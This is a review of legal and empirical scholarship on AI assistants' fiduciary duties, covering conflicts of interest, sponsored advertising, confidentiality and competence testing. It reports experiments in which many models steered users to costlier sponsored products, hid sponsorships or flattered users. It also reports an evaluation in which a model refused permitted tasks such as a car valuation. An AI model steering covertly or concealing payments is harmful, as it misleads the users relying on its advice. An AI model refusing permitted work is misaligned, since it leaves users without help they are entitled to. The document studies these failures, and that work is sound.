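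Marks (2026) argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that a fiduciary duty depends on how a company designs and markets an AI system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users in fact rely on it. His spectrum runs from products that companies deliberately sell in roles fiduciaries traditionally fill to products that users treat as authorities even though the systems never presented themselves that way. An app sold as a medical adviser could owe its users loyalty from their first question. However, its duties would extend only to what it undertook to do, because a "doctor bot is not a doctor" and users may reasonably expect something different from it.

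Most unusually, Marks argues that what a product says in conversation can create the duty. If a deployer advertises a general writing assistant with no thought of medicine, but the assistant tells a worried user that it will look after them, the deployer would owe duties as a result. This gives deployers a strong reason to control how their assistants present themselves, but it could also lead them to attach a disclaimer to every answer. Marks would not let a company avoid the duty through standard terms of service, but a clear statement in the conversation could change what users reasonably expect. Courts would therefore have to decide when a warning is sincere and when the rest of the product contradicts it.

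Marks and Lange also divide responsibility differently. Suppose a bank offers a debt adviser built on another company's model, and the adviser flatters customers and steers them towards the bank's own loans. The flattery comes from the developer's training, and the steering from the bank's instructions. Lange would assign each duty to whoever holds the relevant control, so the developer would answer for the flattery and the bank for the steering. Marks would make the deployer, here the bank, answer for both because it offered the product to the customer. His rule is simpler for customers, who could complain to the bank without working out which company caused the problem. But the bank would be answering for training it cannot see or change. It could require information and compensation from the developer in their contract, if it has enough bargaining power.

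According to Marks, courts could start imposing these duties without new legislation, because they have always recognised new fiduciary relationships by looking at the facts. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) disagree in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief. They expect that a statute or regulation will be necessary, because agency law requires a principal to control the agent's actions directly, and a user does not control the developer or the deployer that way. But many fiduciaries, including many advisers, are not agents. The brief's objection is therefore strong against treating the company as the user's agent but weaker against Marks's approach. Under his approach, however, nobody would know in advance which products courts would include.

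Genasci Smith and colleagues would limit the duty to assistants that act with authority the user has delegated, such as one that books travel or moves money, and would begin with health care and finance. Their model is an American pensions statute that makes a company a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. This limit makes the duty predictable, but it would exclude an assistant that only advises a patient on whether to have an operation, and advice is a large part of what people rely on professionals for.

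### Agents without intentions

Legal liability often depends on what someone intended or knew, so a company might try to avoid it by giving a task to software, which does not have intentions in the way that people do. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose two familiar legal methods to prevent this. The law can attribute an intention to an actor, as when it presumes that people intend the foreseeable results of their actions. Alternatively, it can ignore intentions and compare conduct with an objective standard, as when courts decide whether a driver was reasonably careful.

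Ayres and Balkin see little reason to be more lenient with AI than with people. Liability sometimes depends on a person's actual state of mind because a stricter rule might frighten people out of legitimate speech or action. An AI program has no liberty to protect and is not afraid of being sued. Ayres and Balkin conclude that nobody should get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one. A company that uses AI for a fiduciary's work would owe its clients the highest standard of care, and would have to train and maintain the program accordingly. The company could be responsible for what the program does on its behalf, for training or supervising it badly, or for offering it to others when harm is foreseeable. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) reaches a similar result by letting courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes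 without making the system a legal person.

Ayres and Balkin's argument is a good answer to a company that blames its software. Marks objects that it assumes what most needs explaining. Ayres and Balkin say what standard applies once AI performs a fiduciary's functions, but they don't say when AI is performing them. A search engine and a therapy app can both answer a question about depression, and deciding whether either is acting as a fiduciary requires something like Marks's inquiry.

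Objective standards also suit care better than loyalty. A court can compare an assistant's answer on drug interactions with what a competent pharmacist would have said. Disloyalty is harder to find in a single answer, because a biased recommendation may still be one that a reasonable adviser might make. Scholars quoted in Boine's *Fiduciary Principles in AI* (2023) describe loyalty as a state of mind and give the example of the retailer Target, which identified pregnant customers from their data and, when coupons for baby products unsettled them, hid those coupons among irrelevant ones. Nobody was injured, but Target was exploiting what it knew about its customers for profit.

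Under Lange's strict version, loyalty depends on whether the company that controls the assistant has an interest opposed to the user's. An investigator can determine that from contracts, revenue figures and training objectives, without attributing a mind to anything. The test therefore works even for a model without intentions, which could be neither loyal nor disloyal if loyalty were only a state of mind.

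A loyal company can still produce a disloyal assistant by accident. Boine distinguishes the company's loyalty from the system's alignment, which is whether the system pursues the goals its users and designers want. She describes a program trained to recognise skin cancer that learned to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of a tumour, because many of the cancer photographs in its training data included a ruler. Its developers had no conflict of interest, so an investigation of the company's finances would have found nothing wrong, and only tests of the program could have revealed the fault.

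### Legal duties for the software itself

Ayres and Balkin treat people and companies as the real parties to any dispute about AI. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes also placing legal duties directly on AI agents, without making them legal persons. The paper defines an AI agent as a system that can do computer-based work as competently as a human expert.

O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to give AI agents duties about as broad as those of humans, and to require companies to design agents that comply. Many crimes and other legal wrongs need only a computer, so capable agents will be able to commit them. Holding the people behind the agents liable would help, but it is a weak safeguard in some settings. Their main example is government, where immunity often protects officials and the state from being sued. Older proposals for law-abiding software assumed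 that programmers would have to translate each law into code, but current models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language, with some reliability. An agent that complied with these duties would be loyal to its user only within the law, much as a lawyer serves a client but must refuse to help with a fraud.

Genasci Smith and colleagues object that software is not a legal person, so a duty placed on it would be unenforceable, and that it owns nothing with which to pay a judgment. In the deterrence condition, the sanction S is zero for a program with no money and no licence, however likely detection is. Whether any other sanction could matter to a model is a separate question about discipline.

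The objection does not defeat the proposal, because a duty can be useful as a design standard even without a penalty for the party that bears it. If the law forbids an agent that gives financial advice from concealing a fee, regulators can test for this, and a company that sells an agent that conceals fees has sold a defective product and bears the penalty. O'Keefe and colleagues present their duties as a complement to the liability of developers, deployers and users, and treating the duties as design standards fits that role well. But a duty on the software does not make anyone answerable, so another rule has to establish who pays if the software breaches it.

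Corporations bear legal duties, but a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), explains why they are a poor precedent for AI agents. The law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, among them Roman associations, Hindu idols and rivers, but these have always acted through human officeholders who could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent can act with no such person in charge. Granting it legal personhood would not change that, and the law can require a human in charge without granting personhood.

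### Serving users and shareholders

If the companies owe the duties, they have to be able to keep them. Whether they could was the main dispute about an earlier proposal to treat online companies as "information fiduciaries" towards the people whose data they hold. The law professor Daniel Solove traces the idea on his website TeachPrivacy. Ian Kerr suggested in 2001 that some internet providers already had all the features of fiduciaries, and Solove made a similar case in 2004. Jack Balkin gave the idea its best-known form in 2016, arguing that companies with special power over people through their data have special duties not to use it against them, and that these duties allow the state to regulate such companies somewhat more than the American guarantee of free speech would otherwise permit.

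The proposal never took hold in law. Lina Khan and David Pozen published the leading criticism in 2019. They argued that a company's directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders. If the company earns its money from users' attention and data, acting in users' best interests means giving up revenue, so the directors cannot fully serve both users and shareholders. Lange also mentions their objections that such duties would be difficult to enforce across an enormous number of users and that the respectable word "fiduciary" might take the place of stronger measures.

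Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that companies in health care and finance already have duties to patients and clients, which exist alongside duties to shareholders and sometimes override them. This seems legally correct. Directors have no duty to break the law for profit, so a legal duty to users would limit what they may do for shareholders, as tax law and safety rules do. The company's financial incentives would still conflict with its duty to users. A private hospital has a similar conflict whenever it could profit from an unnecessary operation, but society still holds that hospitals owe duties to their patients.

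The comparison is less reassuring for a company whose revenue depends on engagement. Lange notes that a financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, so a regulator can ban the commission without interfering with the adviser's judgement. But a developer may train an assistant partly to increase engagement, and then the conflict of interest helps shape the assistant's judgement. Subscriptions would reduce the pressure to serve advertisers, but the company would still want subscribers to renew. Training can also produce flattery without any commercial motive.

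Marks explains the earlier proposal's failure differently. Social networks and search engines lack the kind of defined purpose that a trustee or doctor has. Their users do not meaningfully delegate anything to them, and are not vulnerable through trust in the way fiduciary law requires. Products sold as advisers or therapists do have these features, which is a good reason to think fiduciary law fits AI assistants better than it fitted Facebook. But this does not answer Khan and Pozen's main point, because the company that sells an AI therapist also has shareholders.

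The most convincing reply accepts their point but treats it as an argument against certain business models rather than against the duty. Under the fiduciary principles that Lange adopts, a company must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it cannot, it must keep the conflict from influencing its judgement, and if that is impossible too, it must stop the conflicted activity. Some ways of earning money from an AI adviser may therefore be incompatible with owing its users loyalty. This counts against the duty only if no adviser could survive commercially without such business models. Enforcing the duty would take a court or regulator willing to shut down a profitable product. If none is willing, Khan and Pozen's fear that the fiduciary label will replace stronger measures looks justified.

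### What developers say their models should do

Developers have written their own rules for how their models should treat people. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. According to Nejati-Mehr and colleagues, it describes honesty as "a core aspect of our vision for Claude's ethical character". Under the constitution, deployers can restrict and adjust what Claude does for users, but they cannot turn it against users' basic interests. Claude should tell users what it cannot help them with, even if a deployer instructs otherwise, so that they can look elsewhere. It should also consider the harm that its conduct could do to Anthropic, but otherwise give the company's interests no special weight when advising people.

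OpenAI's 2025 versions of the Model Spec rank instructions in a chain of command. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the deployer's (the document calls the deployer the "developer"), then the user's. The Model Spec also says that the model should not pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal of its own.

Under both documents, users get some of what a loyal adviser would give them, but they don't come first as a fiduciary's clients must. When a deployer and a user want different things, the deployer's instructions normally prevail, within limits. By contrast, a lawyer paid by a client's employer must still take the client's side. The developers' approach is reasonable for a shop's customer-service assistant, which users don't expect to recommend a competitor, but much less so for a product that a bank or clinic presents as the user's own adviser.

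General rules on honesty face a related difficulty, which Nejati-Mehr and colleagues trace to the unsettled social role of AI. People's duties of honesty depend on their roles. A defence lawyer who keeps quiet in court about facts that would hurt her client is not being dishonest, provided she does not mislead the court, but a friend who kept back something equally important might be. A therapist may decline to answer a question that a professor would discuss in a seminar. An assistant may act as tutor, salesperson and confidant within an hour, often with no clear sign of which role it has. A general rule requiring honesty does not settle how much the assistant must volunteer, for example whether it must mention a cheaper product that its deployer does not sell.

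### Good conduct that nobody owes

Developers could make their rules stricter and train models to follow them very closely, but that would not by itself create a duty. Suppose a developer trains an assistant to recommend the cheapest suitable loan, and it does so every time, as a loyal adviser would. The next month the developer retrains it to favour lenders that pay a referral fee. If the developer owed its users nothing and had promised them nothing, they have lost a good service but have no more claim against the developer than a café's customers have against the café when the coffee gets worse. A duty of loyalty would have given them a right to unbiased advice and someone to hold responsible for the change.

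Erickson considers the objection that an AI assistant is a tool, like a hammer, and so cannot owe loyalty, and replies that the companies that design and deploy it can. This reply is sound if the company's duty covers its power to change the assistant as well as the answers the assistant gives today. A hospital that wants a conscientious doctor to behave worse has to persuade or replace her. An assistant's nearest equivalent to her scruples is a set of trained dispositions in a file that the developer owns and can edit for every user at once. Users of even a scrupulous assistant therefore depend on whoever decides what the next version will be like.

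## Loyalty: conflicts of interest and confidentiality

A user usually cannot see why an assistant recommended one lender or clinic over another. Clients of human advisers have the same problem, and fiduciary law deals with it mainly by restricting what the adviser may gain. A court can often establish who paid an adviser even when it cannot tell whether the advice was the best available. The same approach could work for AI companies, whichever of them owes the duty, because their contracts and training objectives leave records.

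### How fiduciary law treats conflicts

A fiduciary may not profit from the role unless the client knows about the profit and agrees to it. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who trades shares on information learned from a client. This is a breach even if the client loses nothing.

If clients had to prove harm, the rule would fail to protect them when they need it most, because they would have to show that an honest adviser would have recommended something else, and several recommendations are usually defensible. The drawback of the strict rule is that it also forbids some arrangements that hurt nobody. Lange defends it by arguing that clients cannot rely on conflicted judgement, however good the adviser's intentions.

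His three remedies are, in order, to eliminate the conflict, neutralise it, or stop the conflicted activity. Refusing commissions eliminates a conflict, while neutralising a conflict leaves it in place but keeps it from influencing the advice.

Lange proposes four neutralising measures for AI developers. The staff responsible for engagement figures should not also design the features that affect users. Independent reviewers should check training and testing against users' interests. The company should record its reasons for decisions that affect users, and identifiable people should answer for those decisions. All four measures leave the company's financial interest in place, and Lange accepts that they can work only if engineers find a way to separate engagement from the objective the model learns.

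The SEC's rule for investment advisers is more permissive, since advisers may disclose a conflict of interest and get the client's informed consent instead of eliminating it. Whether this is enough for AI assistants depends on how users respond to disclosures, which researchers have begun to test.

### The conflicts an assistant can have

Advertising is the most visible conflict of interest. OpenAI has started to put advertisements into ChatGPT (Wu, Liu and colleagues, *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, 2026). A company can show a labelled advertisement beside an answer that the model wrote without knowing who the sponsors were, much as a newspaper prints advertisements beside its articles. This largely removes the conflict within each answer, although the company still earns more if users stay longer. A company can also tell the model who the sponsors are and ask it to favour them, in which case sponsors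 are paying to change the advice itself.

A deployer may also earn a commission when the user buys from a partner. It could eliminate this conflict of interest by charging the user instead. Taking the same commission from every seller would only reduce the conflict, because the deployer would still gain when the user bought something rather than nothing.

A company that sells its own products and also offers a shopping agent has a conflict of interest that it can hardly eliminate without giving up one or the other. In April 2025 Amazon introduced "Buy for Me", an agent that buys from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving the Amazon app, and in May 2026 it merged this into "Alexa for Shopping". Genasci Smith and colleagues say that users do not learn how the agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives, or whether advertising relationships affect its recommendations.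 They describe an incentive but offer no evidence that the agent actually steers shoppers.

Training for engagement or approval is harder to judge, because companies need some signal of whether an answer was good. Lange distinguishes three kinds. Signals that track real benefit to the user create no conflict. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect substitute, and relying on them is at first a question of competence rather than loyalty. It becomes disloyal if the company knows that flattery raises the ratings and does nothing because correcting the problem would reduce engagement. Training on figures tied to retention or revenue creates a conflict from the start.

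Finally, users' conversations are valuable to the company that runs the assistant. People tell assistants about their illnesses, debts and legal troubles, and the company could use this information to target advertising or train its next model. The operator of a shopping agent could learn what competitors charge from the purchases the agent makes for users. Most of this conflict of interest is easy to eliminate in principle, because the company can answer a question without using the conversation for anything else.

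### Experiments with sponsored recommendations

Wu and colleagues tested what models do when a deployer's interests conflict with the user's. They gave 23 models the role of a travel company's assistant and suggested, rather than ordered, that the models prioritise airlines that paid the company a commission. A user then asked for a flight, and the model had to choose between a cheap one and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

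Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it 64.1% of the time to users whose occupations suggested wealth and 48.6% of the time to poorer users, a difference that a human fiduciary could not justify by the client's ability to pay.

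Models that resisted a sponsor were not always candid. In a related test, Claude 4.5 Opus failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time, compared with 89% for GPT-5.1. When the sponsor was a predatory lender and the user's question made a loan relevant, GPT-5.1 recommended the lender 71% of the time.

The experiment shows that a deployer can obtain disloyal advice with little effort. The results ranged from 28% to 83% under the same instruction, which suggests that developers' training makes a large difference. The models were doing roughly what the deployer had asked, as a human sales assistant would. Newer models have since replaced all of them, and the experiment does not show that any real travel company gives such instructions.

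Users can protect themselves easily, at least in this setting. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four of the experiments with twelve models and found that a short request for a table removed the preference for sponsored products in all of them, except when the products were harmful, such as predatory loans. The request helps only people who think to make it, and those who most need protection may be the least likely to suspect anything.

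*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured the effect on people by having 2,012 regular e-book readers each choose a book to keep from a large catalogue. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

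| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, placed near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, shown first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

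People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Showing sponsored books first in the chat made little difference compared with the search page, but telling the model to persuade nearly tripled the rate. An advertisement near an answer is therefore probably a much smaller threat than a model told to sell.

The experiment did not find that the steering hurt anyone. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were as good as the rest. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and those whom the model had persuaded were about as likely to keep it as those who had used the search page. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) also stresses this point. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of persuaded participants who kept their book fell by about five percentage points. There would be little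 to object to under a rule that required harm, but an adviser who took money for such steering without telling the client would breach the strict rule.

Choosing a free e-book is also a low-stakes decision. People might resist more when choosing a mortgage, or they might depend on the assistant more because they know less about mortgages than about novels.

Deterrence depends on clients noticing a breach, but only 22.3% of participants in the ordinary persuasion group and 14.6% in the covert group said they had noticed any bias. The researchers asked them directly, which doesn't normally happen after a real purchase, so the share who would notice in daily life is probably lower.

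### Flattery

An AI assistant's flattery can serve the company's interests even when no sponsor is involved. Researchers call this flattery sycophancy, and training on human ratings encourages it. Many researchers fear that it pushes people further in whatever direction they already lean.

The largest test so far of how flattery affects decisions found the opposite. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of thirty, such as how to invest, how much to give to a stranger and how to forecast a share price. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone or after talking to an assistant, which was either an ordinary one or one instructed to be more sycophantic. If flattery makes people more extreme, talking to the assistant should widen the gap between those leaning in opposite directions.

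The ordinary assistant flattered users and was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported their leaning than one that opposed it. Yet it narrowed the gap between the two sides by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who decided alone, and accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer. The more sycophantic assistant favoured supporting arguments by 59 points and narrowed the gap less, but did not widen it. Of 249 researchers who predicted the results, 82.3% expected the ordinary assistant to widen the gap.

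Conlon and Schwardmann think that users expect flattery and discount it. Someone who knows that a friend praises every plan can still learn something from faint praise. In line with this, the gap narrowed more among people who used AI at least weekly. They also found little sign that the market rewards extra flattery. Participants found the more sycophantic assistant less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. The ordinary assistant was about as sycophantic as the average of 102 other models from 17 companies, and models were not becoming more sycophantic over time.

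This is good evidence against the simplest version of the fear, but the conversations were short and mostly concerned decisions that economists study. The experiment could not detect the harm Lange worries about, in which people talk to an assistant for months and gradually come to see themselves or the world less accurately. Conlon and Schwardmann also cite a study in which people who had talked to a sycophantic model were less willing to repair a quarrel than those who had talked to one designed to challenge them.

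Sponsorship is also harder for users to correct for than flattery. They can learn that an assistant generally agrees with them and adjust for it, but the bias from sponsorship changes with the sponsor, so experience with last month's recommendations may not help them judge today's.

### How to test for loyalty

The instruction to "act in the user's interest" is too vague to test. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), a report commissioned by Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, uses a written contract to define each duty as conduct that a tester can observe. The duty of loyalty, for example, bars an assistant from letting a seller's payments influence a recommendation without disclosure. A second document lists what the user has authorised, such as purchases of up to $200 from approved sellers.

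The evaluation has 47 scenarios, 40 about consumers and 7 about businesses. In each, the model receives the duties and the authorisations as instructions and then answers a request. Seven rule-based scorers check for specific conduct, such as asking for confirmation before a purchase. A second model then judges the answer against a description of what a loyal agent would do.

The judge passed 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. In each of the seven failures, the model let its user down by refusing to do something it was allowed to do, not by acting out of greed or bias. When a user asked for the market value of a 2018 Honda Civic, it replied that valuations were outside its authority, although its instructions restricted only purchases. According to Greenwood, a model with many cautious instructions refuses when in doubt.

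The results are weak evidence about today's assistants, because Greenwood tested GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. They are even weaker evidence about resistance to bribes, because only two of the 40 consumer scenarios included a payment from a seller that the conflict-of-interest scorer could check. The model passed both, but in one of them it recommended televisions without mentioning the affiliate relationships it was supposed to disclose. In a third scenario, the expected answer included a 5% referral commission, but the scorer's data did not. An earlier run counted this as a pass because the scorer had detected no payment. Greenwood corrected the error, and the scorer now marks such cases as not applicable.

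One answer can rarely show whether a payment influenced it, since the sponsored television might really be the best. A better test asks for the same recommendation many times, with and without the payment:

steering = (share recommending the product when its seller pays) − (share recommending it when nobody pays)

If a model recommends a television 30% of the time without a commission and 70% of the time with one, the commission accounts for the difference of 40 percentage points. Testers can make this comparison without knowing which television is best, so it works even for advice that is hard to check. Salvi and colleagues isolated the effect of sponsorship in a similar way, by choosing the sponsored books at random.

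The comparison requires switching the payment on and off, which usually only the deployer can do. If training has built a preference for the company's own products into the weights, there may be no unbiased version to compare with. An assistant can also steer users by which questions it asks, for example by never asking about their budget. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* studies this possibility, though only with simulated shoppers.

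Even a perfect score on Greenwood's scenarios would not show that an assistant is loyal in use. The model was given the contract, whereas a deployer's real instructions may contain a list of sponsors instead. The scenarios were single exchanges, and Greenwood notes that they do not test whether an assistant stays loyal over a long conversation or under deliberate manipulation. He also says that the evaluation is not a certification. Independent testers could go further. *Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents*, from Consumer Reports, describes a 2025 Stanford workshop where a Consumer Reports vice president proposed that consumer groups develop standard tests of loyalty claims, as they have long done for product reliability.

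### What companies accept in their terms

Greenwood also examined the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as they stood on 19 April 2026. None of the four companies accepted duties of loyalty, care or confidentiality like those in his contract, though none expressly denied being a fiduciary. They left users to bear the risk of relying on the assistant. Google told users not to rely on its services for medical, legal or financial advice, and OpenAI's users agreed not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice. Anthropic limited its total liability to $100 or the user's last six months of payments, whichever was greater. Paying subscribers got the same legal terms as everyone else.

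Such terms can change quickly. Four versions of xAI's terms for Grok are dated in the first half of 2025. If Lange and Marks are right that a product's design can create duties despite its terms, then the terms do not settle what the companies owe.

Greenwood thinks the companies' caution is legitimate, because the full liability of an agent might be commercially unmanageable. But he points out that companies selling software to law firms often agree to act as the firms' confidential agents, since lawyers could not safely use the software otherwise. He concludes that the consumer terms reflect a choice about the market and could be different. A company that builds an assistant on someone else's model could accept limited duties in its own contract, even if the model's developer accepts none.

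### Disclosure and the four proposed obligations

Genasci Smith and colleagues would not leave this to voluntary contracts. They propose that developers and deployers of agents that act for consumers should have at least four obligations:

1. They should disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the agent's decisions, such as referral fees or revenue sharing.
2. They must not let the agent steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially undermine users' interests.
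3. They should use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
4. They should obtain the user's express consent before the agent takes certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

The second obligation is weaker than the traditional rule because it covers only steering that does material damage, so the persuasion in the e-book experiment might not breach it. An undisclosed payment for that persuasion would still breach the first obligation. The proposal therefore relies on disclosure for much of its protection against subtle steering.

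The brief itself argues that disclosure is not enough. Consumers can use it only if they have time, attention, skill and an acceptable alternative. Someone who delegates a task to an agent may never see the options it rejected or the moment it chose. Aguirre and colleagues made a similar objection in 2020. They expected companies to bury the declarations in terms that nobody reads or, if the law forbade that, to repeat them so often that users would ignore them, as they do website privacy notices.

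The e-book experiment supports these doubts. Participants who got a warning and saw the labels still chose sponsored books 55.5% of the time, and the drop from 61.2% was not statistically significant. The experiment cannot rule out a modest benefit, but it makes a large one unlikely, at least for choices like these.

There is still a good case for disclosure. Some people would accept a little commercial influence in exchange for a free assistant, and a ban would take that choice away. Labels roughly doubled the detection score, which matters if users who spot a bias complain or switch to another product. Disclosure also helps journalists and regulators, who can run the comparison described above if they know which sellers pay, and a false declaration is easier to prove than a biased recommendation. And if Conlon and Schwardmann are right that people discount a bias they expect, telling users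 about the bias should help them discount it.

On the present evidence, disclosure seems worth requiring but too weak to justify letting a company steer users. This favours Lange's order of remedies over the SEC's rule, particularly when users are ill or in debt and unlikely to study a label. But a ban on steering is useful only if someone outside the company can detect violations. Genasci Smith and colleagues acknowledge that users will rarely see such breaches and that each one usually does them little harm, so few will sue.

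### Confidentiality

Loyalty also covers what an adviser does with a client's secrets. A lawyer has a duty to keep them confidential. In addition, attorney-client privilege generally prevents a court from forcing either the lawyer or the client to reveal what they told each other in confidence for the purpose of legal advice. A related rule, the work product doctrine, protects material prepared for a lawsuit.

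In February 2026, an American judge considered whether conversations with a consumer assistant get the same treatment. Bradley Heppner, the target of a securities fraud investigation, had lawyers but also used Claude on his own initiative to analyse his legal position. FBI agents who searched his home found 31 documents recording these exchanges, according to Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026). He had created them after receiving a grand jury subpoena and later gave them to his lawyers.

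In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) allowed prosecutors to read the documents. Claude is not an attorney, which in his view was enough to defeat the claim of privilege. Anthropic's privacy policy also counted against Heppner because it allowed disclosure to the authorities. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes in a memo that such clauses are fairly standard well beyond AI, so this part of the reasoning could apply to many other services. The work product claim failed too, because Heppner's lawyers had not directed him to use Claude. The documents did not become privileged when he later gave them to his lawyers.

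Rakoff wrote that if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude, it might have functioned like "a highly trained professional" acting as the lawyer's agent (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel*). American courts have long extended privilege to such helpers. The leading case, from 1961, concerned an accountant whose help a lawyer needed to advise a client.

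Other courts have been more protective, including two that Greenwood describes. A week before Rakoff's written opinion, a federal court in Michigan held in *Warner v. Gilbarco* that material a litigant without a lawyer had prepared with AI was protected work product. In March, a federal court in Colorado also protected AI-assisted material as work product in *Morgan v. V2X*, but limited how the litigant could use AI. A court in Texas went further and held that consultations with ChatGPT about a commercial dispute were privileged, as Gil (2026) reports in *You Consulted AI Before Turning to a Lawyer*, an article in the Israeli newspaper Globes.

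The Michigan and Colorado rulings do not directly contradict *Heppner*, because they concern work product, a doctrine that in civil cases expressly covers documents a party prepares without a lawyer. The Texas ruling is harder to reconcile with *Heppner*. For now, someone who asks an assistant about a legal problem cannot know whether an opponent will be able to read the conversation.

The main argument for extending legal privilege to conversations with AI assistants is that people who cannot afford a lawyer also need to describe their situation honestly to get useful advice. The main argument against it is that privilege keeps evidence from courts, and society accepts this partly because lawyers have duties and can lose their licences. An AI company that accepts no such duties would get the privilege for its product without the obligations. A privilege limited to assistants whose providers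 accept enforceable duties of loyalty and confidentiality would meet part of this objection.

Companies could provide ordinary confidentiality without waiting for the courts, since they already sell it to businesses. According to Greenwood, OpenAI does not train its models on business customers' data by default, and it requires a special agreement before a customer may process patients' health information through its programming interface. Google, by contrast, advised consumers using Gemini not to enter confidential information they would not want human reviewers to see. That advice is honest, but a patient who follows it may leave out an important symptom.

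A company can promise not to exploit or sell a conversation, but it cannot promise that a court will respect the secrecy of any text it keeps. Deleting the text leaves less for anyone to demand, but conflicts with another duty that Lange argues developers have, to look for harms that build up slowly across many conversations. Lange admits that this requires them to watch users more closely. A company that erased every conversation immediately would protect its users' secrets but could not discover that its assistant had been misleading them for months.

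## Care: testing competence, certifying and licensing

An assistant with no conflicts of interest can still give dangerous advice, and the duty of care covers that kind of failure. Professions try to prevent it partly by testing people before they may practise, and some doctors and lawyers now propose testing and licensing AI models in much the same way.

### What a careful adviser does

A doctor whose patient reports a headache has to know what causes headaches. She also has to ask how suddenly it began, because the patient may not know this matters. She should say how sure she is, send the patient to a specialist if the problem is beyond her, and check later whether the treatment worked. Lawyers and financial advisers have to do the same with contracts and pensions.

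Testers can examine an AI model on most of this, though each part needs a different kind of test:

- For knowledge, examination questions with agreed answers are enough.
- For questions before advice, the tester holds a conversation, withholds a decisive fact and sees whether the model asks for it.
- For stated uncertainty, the tester compares confidence with results. If a model calls a hundred answers 80% certain, about eighty of them should be right.
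- For referral, the tester needs some cases that call for a professional and some that do not. An assistant that sent everybody to hospital would pass a test made up only of emergencies.

Follow-up depends less on the model than on the tools the deployer has connected, as with the promises that Tang and colleagues tested.

### Why an examination reveals less about a model

Examiners cannot test a young doctor on everything she will meet in practice, so they ask a few hundred questions and infer the rest. This is reasonable because people who have one of the abilities a doctor needs tend to have the others. Someone who has learned enough medicine to pass has usually spent years among teachers and patients, and can also hold a conversation, notice that a patient is frightened, and recognise the same illness when two people describe it differently. Supervised practice then lets senior colleagues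 spot the exceptions. Rozema's comparison of lawyers licensed with and without a bar exam suggested that the inference is shaky even for people.

A model's mix of abilities is stranger than a person's. It may outscore most doctors on a licensing exam and still omit an obvious question. Its training text may include the exam questions or close copies, in which case part of its score comes from memorization.

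*MentalHospital* (2026), a simulation of psychiatric consultations, compared 12 models with 8 experienced clinicians and 14 medical trainees. On objective measures of clinical competence, the trainees scored 27 percentage points higher than the strongest specialised medical model, and the clinicians scored 37 points higher. In subjective ratings, the best models scored higher than the clinicians on treatment choices (3.48 against 2.96) and diagnostic rigour, but lower on interviewing (3.72 against 4.25). This mix of strengths and weaknesses would be unusual in a human trainee, so an examiner's experience with people is a poor guide to judging the models.

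Testers can put ten thousand cases to a model overnight, which no medical board could do with a doctor. At that scale, they can measure many things that examiners of people have to infer. But the measurements are useful only if the test cases resemble people's real consultations with the model.

### What happens with real users

A randomised experiment provides the best evidence that they may not. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK up to two of ten medical scenarios each, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed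 the relevant conditions.

Three groups of participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a health website. Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models and, in another test, had a model play the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
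|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used an assistant chose the right course of action about as often as the control group did, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

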